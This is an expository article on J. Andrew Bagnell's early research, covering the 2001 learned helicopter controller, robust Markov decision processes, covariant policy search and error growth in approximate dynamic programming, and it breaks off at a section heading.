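# J. Andrew Bagnell's early work on policy search and robust decision-making, 2001–2005

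## Learned models, policy search and the 2001 helicopter flight

James Andrew (Drew) Bagnell researches robotics and machine learning. He co-founded the self-driving-vehicle company Aurora and is its chief scientist. According to Aurora, he has a doctorate in robotics from Carnegie Mellon University and was a professor there from 2004 to 2018. On his page at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, he describes a particular interest in "systems for which we can obtain at best a partial model".

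Bagnell's doctoral thesis, *Learning Decisions* (2004), named uncertainty, approximation and robustness as three connected concerns. Classical optimal control assumes that the controller knows the exact state of the system, which no real robot does, and performance can collapse when the assumption fails. Large problems can't be solved exactly, so they require approximation. Where failure has serious consequences, a controller should still work despite errors in the learned model, whether they come from scarce data or from a class of models that can't represent the true dynamics.

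Three years before the thesis, Bagnell and Schneider (2001) had dealt with all of this on a real machine, a small unmanned helicopter, in *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods*. Jeff Schneider was a researcher at the same institute.

### Helicopter control as a decision problem

Helicopters are hard to fly because every correction has side effects. In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2003), Ng, Kim and colleagues gave the example of the tail rotor. It stops the body from spinning under the main rotor but also pushes the helicopter sideways, so the helicopter must tilt slightly to one side to hover in place.

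The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). Its state is everything about the present that matters for the future. For a helicopter, this is roughly its position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation, which take twelve numbers to describe. Its actions are the settings of the controls. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. The next state is uncertain partly because of gusts. A reward scores each moment, for instance by how close the helicopter is to its target. "Markov" means that the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

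The state of a helicopter in flight is not known exactly, because sensors measure position and orientation imperfectly and some influences have no sensor at all. Abbeel, Coates and Ng pointed out in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010) that a helicopter stirs up a large flow of air, whose state strongly affects how the helicopter responds. An MDP in which the decision-maker receives only a noisy or incomplete signal of the state is a partially observed MDP, or POMDP.

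A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state or observation. For a machine, a policy is a controller. It might move the stick forward by a certain amount when the nose is two degrees too high. The value function of a policy gives the expected future reward from each state under that policy. A steep bank close to the ground has a low value even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Each policy also has a state distribution, which is how often it visits each state. Flight data describe the states that the pilot visited, but a new controller may well visit others.

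The textbook way to find a good policy is dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, then picks the best action in each state. This scales badly, since a grid with ten levels for each of twelve variables has a trillion cells, and partial observation makes the problem harder still. In policy search, the designer instead fixes a simple form of controller with a few adjustable numbers and looks directly for the numbers that perform best, even though a better policy may exist outside that form. Bagnell and Schneider justified this by experience, arguing that exact solutions of POMDPs are intractable in general, while simple, structured controllers often do well enough in practice.

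### The trouble with the best-fitting model

Any method that tests controllers in simulation needs a model. Abbeel and colleagues note that nobody can predict a helicopter's dynamics accurately from its dimensions and specifications alone, so part of the model has to come from flight data. Traditional model-based reinforcement learning fitted the single most likely model and computed the best policy as if that model were the true one, an approach called certainty equivalence.

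The objection to planning with a learned model concerns the search as much as the statistics. A planner searches for the policy that scores highest under the model, and some policies score highly only because the model's errors overstate their performance. A more extensive search is more likely to select one of these policies.

Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* had shown the effect in simulation in 1996. The task was to move a cart quickly to a target while keeping a pole balanced on top. Schneider fitted a model to 50 data points, all from gentle motion near balance, and planned as if the model were correct. The controller worked when the cart started 12 units from the target but crashed when it started further away. Schneider traced the failure to the planned path, which strayed far from the region the data covered.

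He then planned with the model's whole predictive distribution and minimised expected cost, which control theorists call caution. Using the same 50 data points, the cautious controller completed a run of 17 units at a cost of 12,393, and the pole never tilted more than 0.13 radians. After two more rounds of collecting data and replanning, the cost dropped to 6,270, and the pole had not fallen once during learning. This is one simulated task, but the comparison is clean because the only change that mattered was whether the planner accounted for the model's uncertainty.

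Bagnell and Schneider carried the idea over to policy search. Let *m* stand for a possible model of the helicopter, and let V(π, *m*) be the expected total reward of policy π if *m* is the truth. Their criterion is the average

V(π) = Σ P(*m* | data) × V(π, *m*),

where the weights P(*m* | data) form the posterior distribution, that is, the probability of each model after the flight data. (For a continuous range of models the sum becomes an integral.) Certainty equivalence puts all the weight on one *m*. They also briefly considered other criteria, which favour robustness or exploration more strongly; Bagnell soon turned to planning for the worst plausible model.

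Averaging over fixed models is hard to combine with dynamic programming. If the true model is unknown but does not change, it is in effect a hidden part of the state, so the task is a POMDP even with perfect sensors. Policy search needs only a score for each candidate controller, which simulated flights can provide if they represent the uncertainty about the model correctly.

### Errors that persist

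In his 1996 planner, Schneider had treated the model's uncertainty as independent random noise at every time step. This kept the dynamic programming simple, but he admitted in the same paper that it was wrong. When the real dynamics are smooth, the model's errors at successive steps are highly correlated.

A small example gives the size of the mistake. Suppose that a controller's risk of crashing is either 0 or 0.1 per step, that the data leave the two equally likely, and that the true figure stays fixed for the whole flight. The chance of surviving 10 steps is

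0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.67.

Treating the uncertainty as new noise at each step makes the risk 0.05 per step, so the probability of surviving 10 steps is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Over 100 steps, this calculation gives 0.006, while the other gives 0.50.

In that case the false assumption makes the controller look too dangerous, but it can just as easily make one look too safe. Suppose the model misjudges sideways drift by an unknown constant amount, typically one centimetre per step. After 500 steps the error is about five metres. Independent errors of the same size would mostly cancel and leave about 22 centimetres, so a planner that assumed independence would greatly underestimate the error.

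The obvious remedy is to draw one model at random from the posterior and fly a whole simulated flight in it. But Bagnell and Schneider used a regression method that makes a separate local prediction for each query, so they had no explicit collection of models to draw from. Their sampler gets the same effect indirectly:

1. Start with the real flight data and an initial state.
2. Let the controller choose an action, and compute the model's probability distribution for the next state.
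3. Draw a next state at random from that distribution.
4. Add this simulated transition to the data, as if the helicopter had really made it, and update the model.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the flight ends, and record the total reward.
6. Delete all the simulated transitions, so that the next flight starts from the real data alone.

Step 4 applies the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a whole flight is the product of each step's probability given the data *and* all the earlier steps. In the crash example, the predicted risk on the first step is 0.05. After one safe step, the harmless model is slightly more likely (0.526 instead of 0.5), and the predicted risk drops to 0.047. After ten safe steps, it is 0.026. The product of the ten survival probabilities is 0.67, which is the correct figure. Within one flight, the sampler's predictions gradually settle on one model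 of the helicopter.

Step 6 matters as much because a simulated flight contains no information about the real helicopter. If such flights were kept as data, the model's estimated uncertainty would keep shrinking based only on its own output.

The procedure is exactly equivalent to drawing a single model when the regression method defines one coherent distribution over models. Locally weighted regression may not define one, because it fits a new local model around each query, so in that case the equivalence is better read as a good approximation. Even then, the procedure keeps errors at neighbouring states correlated, which the noise assumption does not.

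Researchers who learn dynamics with Gaussian processes, a regression method that puts a probability distribution over functions, later had to correct the same mistake. *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2019) explains, in nearly the same terms as the crash example, that assuming independence turns constant but unknown parameters into process noise. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, showed that earlier work on propagating uncertainty had wrongly assumed that successive predicted states were independent. A survey, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), describes sampling whole trajectories by repeatedly reconditioning the model, which is essentially the 2001 procedure. This method scales poorly to long horizons, and the survey also covers approximations that require less computation.

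### From pilot data to a flying controller

The helicopter was a Yamaha R-50, which is about 3.6 metres long and can lift a payload of 20 kilograms. Bagnell and Schneider's learned controller handled pitch, roll and horizontal motion, while existing hand-tuned controllers handled yaw (the direction of the nose) and heave (vertical motion). A human pilot flew the helicopter to provide the data, which Bagnell and Schneider reduced from 100 samples a second to 10.

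They fitted a locally weighted Bayesian regression to these data. In the version Schneider described in 1996, each prediction comes from a linear model fitted to data points whose weights fall off exponentially with squared distance from the query. Because the regression is Bayesian, each prediction is a probability distribution rather than a single number. The distribution is well defined even where there are no data, which Schneider considered at least as important as accuracy where data are plentiful.

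The controller had 10 adjustable parameters. To score one setting of them, Bagnell and Schneider simulated 30 flights of 500 steps, or 50 seconds, each. They discounted rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, so a reward at the end of a flight counted for about 8 per cent of an immediate one. Any flight that left the region covered by the pilot's data incurred a penalty of 10⁶. One such flight in 30 could worsen the average score by as much as 33,000, enough to rule out almost any candidate. The penalty addressed the failure that Schneider had seen in the cart task, where the planner found its best path in a region for which the model had no data.

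If each controller meets different random gusts in simulation, a bad one may beat a good one by luck and mislead the search. Ng and colleagues note that Bagnell and Schneider used a method called PEGASUS to prevent this. Nearly every simulator calls a random number generator and then computes the next state deterministically from the result. PEGASUS draws all the random numbers in advance and reuses them for every controller. This makes the estimated score a deterministic function of the controller's parameters, which any standard optimiser can maximise. When Ng and colleagues instead used fresh random numbers for each evaluation, they could not learn any reasonable controller for their own helicopter.

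PEGASUS also guarantees that, with high probability, its estimates are close to the true scores in the simulator for all policies in the class at once. The number of simulated flights this requires grows only polynomially in the relevant quantities. The method controls sampling error but not model error, so averaging over models was still necessary.

Bagnell and Schneider searched with a simplex method, which keeps a small set of candidate settings and repeatedly replaces the worst one. They restarted it several times to avoid poor local solutions. The method needs no derivatives, which made it a sensible choice, because a crash penalty that jumps from zero to a million makes derivatives unreliable. Ng and colleagues, who used a similar crash penalty of 50,000, sometimes found their derivative estimates numerically unstable.

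Before any flight, Bagnell and Schneider tested the controllers on a separate simulator, a linear model of the helicopter with 14 state variables. The controller tuned to the single best-fitting model was nearly unstable in this simulator. The one tuned to the distribution of models had lower loop gain, meaning it reacted less strongly to a given error. They used this controller on the helicopter, which flew successfully in wind and gusts.

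Averaging should lead to the lower gain, as a system with a single variable shows. Let *x* be the distance from the target, let the controller apply a correction of −*kx*, and let the machine respond with strength *b*. Each step then multiplies the distance by 1 − *bk*. If the best estimate is *b* = 1, the optimal gain is *k* = 1, which removes the error in one step. But if the real *b* is 2.1, that controller multiplies the error by −1.1 at each step, and the machine swings ever more widely from side to side. A gain of 0.6 is slower under the best estimate, leaving 40 per cent of the error after one step, but it is stable in both cases. Because an unstable flight is much worse than a sluggish one, even a modest probability of *b* = 2.1 is enough to pull the average towards the lower gain.

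The successful flight shows that a controller learned from pilot data and tuned against a distribution of models could fly a real helicopter. The evidence that it flew *because* of the distribution is weaker. Bagnell and Schneider report no flight of the controller tuned to the single model, understandably given the risk to the helicopter, so the comparison rests on the simulator alone. The test was fair in that the simulator was not the model used for training, but success in simulation had not always carried over to real helicopters. Ng and colleagues mention an earlier controller for their R-50, designed with μ-synthesis, a technique built for robustness, that flew in simulation and failed on the real machine. The account of the 2001 flights is also mostly qualitative, so a reader cannot tell how close the controller came to its limits.

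Another weakness is the small number of simulated flights. A failure that occurs in 2 per cent of flights has about a 55 per cent chance (0.98³⁰) of never appearing in a sample of 30, and an average over plausible models estimated from that sample would then not account for it. Searching longer on those 30 flights does not help, because PEGASUS reuses the same random numbers.

### Later learned helicopter flight

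An older biography, VideoLectures' *Drew Bagnell*, lists "the first reinforcement learning algorithm for helicopter control" among his contributions. Abbeel and colleagues also credit the 2001 work with sustained autonomous hover, but Ng and colleagues note that it covered only the two cyclic pitch controls, which tilt the rotor plane.

Their own 2003 controller operated all four controls of an R-50. They fitted a model to 339 seconds of a pilot's flying, kept another 140 seconds for testing, and ran PEGASUS with 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds each. The learned policy hovered more steadily than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha, and an extended version flew three manoeuvres from the hardest class of a model-helicopter competition. They used one stochastic model instead of a distribution over models, but still had to consider persistent errors. They worried that correlations missing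 from their noise model might make the real variation much larger than predicted, so they checked the predictions against held-out flight data over increasingly long periods. The 2001 sampler had addressed the same danger by building persistent errors into its simulations.

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) reported the first autonomous flip and sideways roll on a real radio-controlled helicopter, along with two kinds of circling manoeuvre called funnels. By 2010 Abbeel, Coates and Ng had helicopters flying whole aerobatic shows and landing without engine power. In aggressive manoeuvres, the accelerations predicted by their general model of the dynamics were sometimes wrong by as much as three times the acceleration of gravity. They suspected that the main cause was how they described the state, which left out the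 moving air and the flexing blades, so more data of the same kind would not have fixed the problem. Instead they collected about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre from an expert pilot, inferred the path the pilot was aiming for, and learned corrections to the model that needed to hold only along that path. If the helicopter then flew badly, they added data from that flight to the model and planned again.

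## Planning for the worst plausible model

Bagnell and Schneider tuned the helicopter controller for average performance across models, so good results under most models could make up for disastrous results under a few. In August 2001, Bagnell, Ng and Schneider adopted a stricter criterion in *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*. They looked for the policy that performs best under the worst model.

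The planner then needs no probability for each model, only an uncertainty set *M*, which contains the transition probabilities that it treats as possible. With V(π, *m*) again standing for the expected total reward of policy π under model *m*, the problem is

max over π of [ min over *m* in *M* of V(π, *m*) ].

The inner minimum finds the worst model for a given policy, and the outer maximum picks the policy whose worst result is highest. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave.

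An example shows how much the criterion matters. A robot can move fast or slowly. A successful fast move is worth 10, a successful slow move is worth 5, and a crash is worth −100. If the crash risk is *p*, the expected value is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p* for the fast move and 5 − 105*p* for the slow one. The estimated risk is 0.02 for the fast move, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.10, and 0.005 for the slow move, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.01.

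| Criterion | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 7.8 | 4.475 |
| Uniform average over the range | 4.5 | 4.475 |
| Worst case in the range | −1 | 3.95 |

The fast move is clearly better under certainty equivalence, almost equal to the slow move under averaging, and worse in the worst case. The worst case depends only on the upper end of each range, so if better data brought the upper end for the fast move below 0.055, the fast move would be better by this criterion too.

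### A game against nature

With many states and steps, the planner can't list all the policies and models. The abstract of the 2001 report states that finding the best policy for the worst model is NP-hard in general, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve a huge class of problems that have no known efficient method. It also states that the problem is tractable if the uncertainty set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two models in the set is also in the set. For example, the range of crash risks from 0 to 0.10 is convex, but a set containing only 0 and 0.10 is not.

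Bagnell and colleagues found the solution by treating the problem as a game. The controller picks actions, and an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, picks transition probabilities from the uncertainty set to minimize the controller's reward. According to the abstract, the game's equilibrium gives both the optimal controller and its value function under the worst model.

In the form now standard, the calculation changes one step of ordinary dynamic programming. The robust Bellman update is

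V(*s*) ← max over *a* of [ min over *p* in P(*s*, *a*) of Σ *p*(*s′*) × (r(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γV(*s′*)) ].

Here P(*s*, *a*) is the set of possible next-state distributions after action *a* in state *s*, r is the reward, and γ is the discount factor. The ordinary update uses a single distribution *p* instead of taking the minimum over P(*s*, *a*). The planner repeatedly updates every state, and each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

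The inner minimum can be easy to compute. In *Planning with Robust (L)RTDP*, Buffet and Aberdeen (2004) followed the approach of the 2001 report, using an interval for each transition probability. Their method starts every outcome at its minimum probability, then gives the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first, up to each one's maximum. Suppose three outcomes are worth −100, 0 and 10, with probability intervals of 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.9. The minimum probabilities add up to 0.6. Of the remaining 0.4, the worst outcome takes 0.1 and the middle one takes 0.3. The worst distribution is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, with an expected value of −5.

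Buffet and Aberdeen also compared a robust plan with an ordinary one on a tiny problem. One action had an estimated 0.3 chance of reaching the goal on each attempt, but the true chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. The other had a known chance of 0.3 and a slightly higher cost per attempt. The ordinary plan chose the uncertain action, with an expected total cost of 2.90 under the estimate, 1.70 under the best model and 8.90 under the worst. The robust plan's expected cost was 3.33 in every case. The ordinary plan's cost averaged 3.52 over the whole range, so here the robust plan was also better on average. Halving the chance of success doubles the expected number of attempts, so bad models raise the cost more than good ones lower it.

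### Nearly Markovian problems and robust control

The 2001 abstract also proposes uncertainty sets for problems that are only "nearly" Markovian, in which the next state depends slightly on the past as well as on the current state and action. Suppose that a fast move has a crash risk of 0.01 after a calm step and 0.06 after a gust, but the state does not record gusts, so no single probability is correct. The planner can put the range from 0.01 to 0.06 in the uncertainty set and let nature choose a value at each step. Nature's options then include every real sequence of calm and gusty steps, so the worst-case value is a lower bound on the policy's real performance.

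The same reasoning applies to another use named in the abstract, bounding the error from coarse sensor readings. When a designer divides a continuous space into cells, each cell contains many true states with slightly different dynamics. A set of models that covers all these dynamics treats the approximation error as model uncertainty. The bound is only useful if the dynamics vary little within each cell, because a wide set gives a very low guarantee.

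Bagnell and colleagues presented the framework as generalising several kinds of control. If each set contains one distribution, nature has no choice, and the problem is ordinary stochastic control. If each set contains every distribution over the reachable next states, nature can pick the worst of those states, which is minimax control. H-infinity control, a standard method of robust control, limits how much a system can amplify a disturbance into error. Engineers can formulate it as a game against an adversary who is penalised for the disturbance's energy.

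### Why convexity is not enough

The claim that convex uncertainty sets make the problem tractable is too broad if taken literally. Adapting work by Goh and colleagues, Grand-Clément proves that even evaluating one fixed policy under its worst model can be NP-hard with a general convex set.

The proof starts from the classic hard problem of deciding whether *n* towns connected by one-way roads have a tour that visits every town once and returns to the start. Each town becomes a state in which the controller has only one action, and nature assigns probabilities to the roads. As usual, the probabilities leaving each town must add up to one, but here the probabilities entering it must too. These conditions define a convex set. The controller receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in the starting town, so nature can lower the total reward by delaying its return. The entry condition keeps the average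 return time to at most *n* steps, so the total discounted reward can't be lower than 1/(1 − γⁿ). Nature can reach exactly that value only if a full tour exists. An efficient method for computing the worst case would therefore also solve the tour problem efficiently.

The entry condition causes the difficulty because it links nature's choices in different towns. The missing assumption is rectangularity, which means that nature's choice for one state and action never restricts its choice for another. (A weaker version lets nature choose separately for each state but links the actions within it.) The robust Bellman update needs this independence because it minimises separately for each state and action. If the uncertainty set doesn't allow all those minima at once, the update computes the value of a model outside the set.

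The abstract of the 2001 report states no such condition, and Iyengar complained in *Robust dynamic programming* (2002) that the report did not discuss rectangularity. Yet the report must have relied on something like it. Nilim and El Ghaoui wrote in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003) that Bagnell and colleagues had given the robust recursion without proof, and the recursion they meant optimises separately for each state and action. The tractability claim is correct for rectangular sets if the inner minimum is easy to compute, but not for convex sets in general, unless every problem in NP has an efficient solution.

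Later work also showed that convexity matters less than the 2001 claim suggests. Grand-Clément shows that when nature chooses separately for each state and action, an optimal policy can be stationary and deterministic even if the sets are not convex. Convexity is needed for a stationary optimum when nature's choices are linked across the actions in a state. Results from 2026 show that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor only if the convex hull of the uncertainty set (the set together with all mixtures of its members) is rectangular by state. The equation can still give the right answer for particular problems that don't meet this condition.

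### Building the set from data

The quality of a robust plan depends on its uncertainty set. Iyengar criticised Satia and Lave's paper, a 1994 paper by White and Eldeib, and the 2001 report for confining the transition probabilities to a polytope, a region with flat faces, without discussing how to construct it. Iyengar also wrote that the resulting problem took at least ten times as much computation as ordinary dynamic programming. Nilim and El Ghaoui wrote that the 2001 report had stated that the problem could be solved in polynomial time for convex sets but had proposed no specific algorithm.

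Both Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui built their sets from statistical confidence regions. In one version, the set contains every distribution that explains the observed transitions nearly as well as the best-fitting one. If *f* is the vector of observed frequencies, the set contains each distribution *p* for which

D(*f* ‖ *p*) = Σ *f*(*j*) log [*f*(*j*) / *p*(*j*)] ≤ *c*.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far *p* is from *f*, and the limit *c* shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose the fast move's estimated crash risk of 0.02 came from one crash in 50 trials. At the 95 per cent level, using the standard large-sample approximation, the set includes risks up to about 0.085, and the fast move's worst-case value is about 0.6. Four crashes in 200 trials give the same estimate, but the set then includes risks only up to about 0.046. The worst-case value rises to about 4.9,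 which is higher than the slow move's 3.95.

These sets require little extra computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui reduced the inner problem to a search over one variable, which repeated halving solves quickly. For a task of *N* steps and a required accuracy ε, robustness multiplies the computation needed for ordinary dynamic programming by a factor proportional to log(*N*/ε). They argued against intervals, which can represent statistical uncertainty poorly and make the plan too cautious. Iyengar obtained similar computational results independently and acknowledged that Nilim and El Ghaoui had them first. He objected that their 2002 report had not proved that the recursion gives the robust value, and had overlooked rectangularity. Their 2003 paper states that result as a theorem and refers to a longer report for the proof.

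If a confidence region contains the true model with 95 per cent probability, the policy will achieve at least its worst-case value over that region with at least the same probability. This guarantee covers only errors caused by scarce data, not those caused by a state description that leaves out something important.

### The price of caution

The main objection to worst-case planning is that it gives up too much ordinary performance. Worst-case planning ignores how likely each model is, so a crash risk of 0.10 determines the decision even when the estimate is 0.02. If the estimate is right, choosing the slow move loses 3.325 per attempt.

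Rectangularity makes planning more cautious because nature can choose the worst value in every state at once. Consider a route through ten states, each with an estimated crash risk of 0.005 and an upper limit of 0.01. The estimates imply a 4.9 per cent chance of crashing along the way, while the upper limits imply 9.6 per cent. If the errors in the ten estimates are unrelated, they are very unlikely to all be at their limits. If the errors are linked, a rectangular set can allow combinations that are impossible. A helicopter's unknown weight, for example, is the same throughout a flight, but a rectangular set lets nature make the helicopter heavy when it climbs and light when it descends.

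Buffet and Aberdeen illustrate the effect with a penalty kick. A goalkeeper dives left with an unknown probability, and a player who shoots left or right at random scores half the time whatever that probability is. If nature may choose the probability separately for each shot direction, the worst case is a goalkeeper who saves every shot, as if seeing it before diving. This change in the model alone lowers the guaranteed chance of scoring from one half to zero.

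Even statistically fitted sets can become more pessimistic in this way. Nilim and El Ghaoui started with one confidence region for all the states, which limits the total divergence. To make the recursion work, they then allowed each state to diverge by that full limit. With 100 states, the total divergence can be 100 times what the original region allowed.

One remedy limits how many states can have probabilities that differ from their estimates. If only two of the ten states on the route can be at their upper limits, the worst-case chance of a crash is 5.8 per cent. Grand-Clément discusses this model, known as "lightning does not strike twice", among the non-rectangular sets that remain manageable under extra assumptions. Another approach represents the uncertain probabilities as fixed mixtures of a few unknown factors, so that one cause can affect many states. This is tractable when the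 reward does not depend on the next state, but otherwise evaluating a policy can be NP-hard even with a single factor. Grand-Clément found the proof of this hardness result with ChatGPT.

The planner can also change the criterion instead of the set. Le Tallec's thesis, *Robust, Risk-Sensitive, and Data-driven Control of Markov Decision Processes*, adds a penalty for unlikely parameters, so an extreme model affects the plan only if its effect on the outcome is bad enough to outweigh the penalty. Minimax regret compares each policy with the best policy for the same model and minimises the largest shortfall. In the robot example, the fast move's largest regret is 6, when its crash risk is 0.10 and the slow move's is 0. The slow move's largest regret is 6.05, when its crash risk is 0.01 and the fast move's is 0. Minimax regret therefore narrowly favours the fast move, reversing the worst-case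 choice. However, the planner needs to know the best achievable value under every model, so the calculation no longer splits neatly into separate states.

A robust plan can also be too cautious because it does not learn. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action always leads to a good state and the other always to a bad one, but the controller does not know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best fixed rule chooses at random on every visit and guarantees a value of 2.37. A policy that chooses at random once, observes the result and then always takes the better action guarantees 4.29. The robust Bellman update cannot find this policy because it lets nature swap the two actions' outcomes at every visit.

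## Two policy search methods of 2003: covariant gradients and dynamic programming over policies

The robust planner of 2001 needed a value for every state, which is impractical for a machine with as many states as a helicopter. The search for the helicopter's controller avoided this, but it adjusted only ten numbers and gave no guarantee about the result. In 2003 Bagnell and his co-authors published two more systematic methods of policy search. Covariant policy search corrects the direction and size of a gradient step. Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP) builds a policy backwards in time and bounds how much worse it can be than a good one.

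### Gradient steps and the choice of units

Gradient ascent changes all of a policy's parameters at once, each in proportion to how steeply the expected reward rises with that parameter. This requires the expected reward to vary smoothly with the parameters, so the policy usually picks actions at random, with probabilities that the parameters control.

The size of a gradient step, however, depends on how the designer writes the policy. Suppose a policy makes one decision between two actions, and the better action is worth 1 more than the other. Let *p* be the probability of choosing the better action, and let its log-odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], equal *k*θ, where θ is the parameter and *k* is a fixed scale. At *p* = 0.5, the slope of the expected reward is *k* × 0.5 × 0.5 = *k*/4. With a step size of 0.1, θ moves by 0.025*k* and the log-odds by 0.025*k*². The log-odds therefore rise by 0.025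 when *k* = 1, which raises the probability to 0.506, but by 2.5 when *k* = 10, which raises it to 0.924, even though both versions describe the same policies and start from the same one.

*Policy Gradient Methods*, a draft chapter of Bagnell's textbook on adaptive control and reinforcement learning, gives an example from Tetris. If the designer includes the number of holes in the stack as a feature 100 times instead of once, the policy can do nothing new, but an ordinary gradient step changes the total weight on holes 100 times as much. In an encyclopedia entry of the same name, Peters and Bagnell note that a robotic system's sensitivity to different parameters can vary by orders of magnitude, and that a small change in one of them may make the system unstable.

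### The distribution over paths

Bagnell and Schneider (2003), in *Covariant Policy Search*, measured a step by how much it changes the probabilities of the paths that the controller produces. A path τ is a whole sequence of states and actions, and its probability is

p(τ | θ) = p(*s*₀) × Π π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, θ) × p(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where the product runs over the time steps. The Fisher information of this distribution is the matrix

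F(θ) = E[ ∇log p(τ | θ) ∇log p(τ | θ)ᵀ ].

The gradient ∇log p(τ | θ), called the score, describes how the path's log-probability changes with each parameter. For a small step Δθ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new path distributions is about ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ. The best small step for a given amount of divergence is therefore

Δθ = α F(θ)⁻¹ ∇J(θ),

where J is the expected reward and α is the step size.

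Computing F seems to require the unknown transition probabilities, but the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain θ. The starting probability and the dynamics have zero gradient, which leaves

∇log p(τ | θ) = Σ ∇log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, θ).

The designer wrote the policy and so can compute every term. The dynamics still determine which paths occur, but the designer can sample paths by running the policy, without a model of the dynamics.

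In the two-action example, F is *k*²/4. Dividing the slope *k*/4 by F gives 1/*k*, so θ moves by 0.1/*k* and the log-odds move by 0.1 whether *k* is 1 or 10. Rescaling the parameters therefore doesn't affect how the policy changes. Under a nonlinear change of parameters, the policy changes match exactly only in the limit of small steps. In the Tetris example, F has no inverse because raising one copy's weight and lowering another's leaves the policy unchanged. A pseudo-inverse solves this by ignoring parameter changes that don't affect the policy.

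Sham Kakade had already brought the natural gradient to policy search in *A Natural Policy Gradient*. He computed the Fisher information of the action probabilities in each state, then averaged it according to how often the policy visits each state. This choice was reasonable, but he did not prove it was the right one. He found that learning curves under different scalings of the parameters did not coincide, and he wrote that the weighting by state made the metric depend on the parameters' scale.

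In the path view, the score has an average of zero in every state, so when the path's total score is multiplied by itself, the products of terms from different time steps cancel on average. For a path of *T* steps, this leaves *T* times Kakade's average. Kakade's matrix is therefore the Fisher information of a single distribution, up to a constant, and does not depend on how the designer writes the parameters. Peters, Vijayakumar and Schaal (2003) also proved that Kakade's gradient was the true natural gradient. Kakade added about 0.001 to the matrix's diagonal to keep it invertible, and that addition does depend on scale, which is probably why his curves differed.

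### Faster learning and trust regions

Bagnell and Schneider reported large improvements over ordinary gradients on some problems. Kakade's experiments show how such gains can arise. In a process with two states, staying in the first earned a reward of 1 and staying in the second earned a reward of 2, but the policy began by spending 80 per cent of its time in the first. The ordinary gradient weights learning by how often the policy visits each state, so the policy quickly learned to stay in the first. The share of time it spent in the second fell from 20 per cent to about one in ten million before it learned to stay there. The natural gradient evened out learning across the two states and reached the optimum about ten million times sooner.

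In Tetris the natural gradient also did far better than the ordinary one. On a smaller board the ordinary gradient eventually caught up, so the natural gradient's advantage there was speed. *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* (2015) similarly says that both methods converge at a linear rate in theory, but that the natural gradient is often much faster in practice.

In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2021) later proved a stronger guarantee for problems small enough to give the policy a separate parameter for each state and action. With exact gradients, the natural gradient method comes within ε of the optimal value after at most 2/[(1 − γ)²ε] iterations. For a discount factor γ of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it needs at most 2,000 iterations, regardless of the number of states. When the gradients are estimated from samples, the learner still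 has to find the states that matter.

A policy with a million parameters has a Fisher matrix with a trillion entries, so large neural networks need a method that takes less computation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the usual one, a conjugate gradient method that finds the step without building the matrix. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO, 2015) also limits how far each update can change the policy, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO, 2017) is designed to do the same with less computation. Jamieson's *Policy Gradient Methods, the NPG, CPI & TRPO*, from a 2026 course at the University of Washington, lists both among the algorithms used in most deep reinforcement learning.

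### How value backups amplify errors

A gradient method improves a policy through many small changes and may stop at a local optimum. Dynamic programming makes larger changes, but in a big problem it has to replace the table of values with a fitted function. Each backup then uses the fitted values of later states to compute targets for earlier ones, so errors in one fit carry into the next.

*Approximate Dynamic Programming*, another chapter of Bagnell's textbook, takes an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy with two states. Both lead to the second state and neither gives a reward, so the true values are zero. The fitted values are *w* for the first state and 2*w* for the second. Starting from *w* = 1 with a discount factor of 0.9, one backup sets both targets to 1.8, and the least-squares fit gives *w* = 1.08. (The chapter prints 1.2, which is the result without discounting.) Every round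 multiplies the error by 1.08, so after 100 rounds it is about 2,200 times larger.

Whether the error shrinks depends on how the fit weights the states. A process that starts in the first state spends nine times as long in the second, after discounting. If the fit weights the states in this proportion, one backup reduces *w* to 0.92, and the error shrinks towards zero. This weighting works for linear functions but not for fitted functions in general.

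Choosing the action with the highest estimated value makes these errors worse. Suppose two actions are equally good, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is too high in three cases out of four, so the planner overestimates the chosen action's value by 0.5 on average. It passes the inflated value back to the previous step, and the resulting policy leads to the overrated states, often those with the least data.

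Kakade and John Langford's conservative policy iteration (2002) limits the damage by changing the policy slowly. At each time step, the new policy follows the improved rule with a small probability α and the old policy otherwise. If α is 0.01, about 90 per cent of ten-step runs follow the old policy throughout, so the state distribution barely changes. The drawbacks are that learning can take many rounds and the final policy is a mixture of all the earlier ones.

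### Storing policies instead of values

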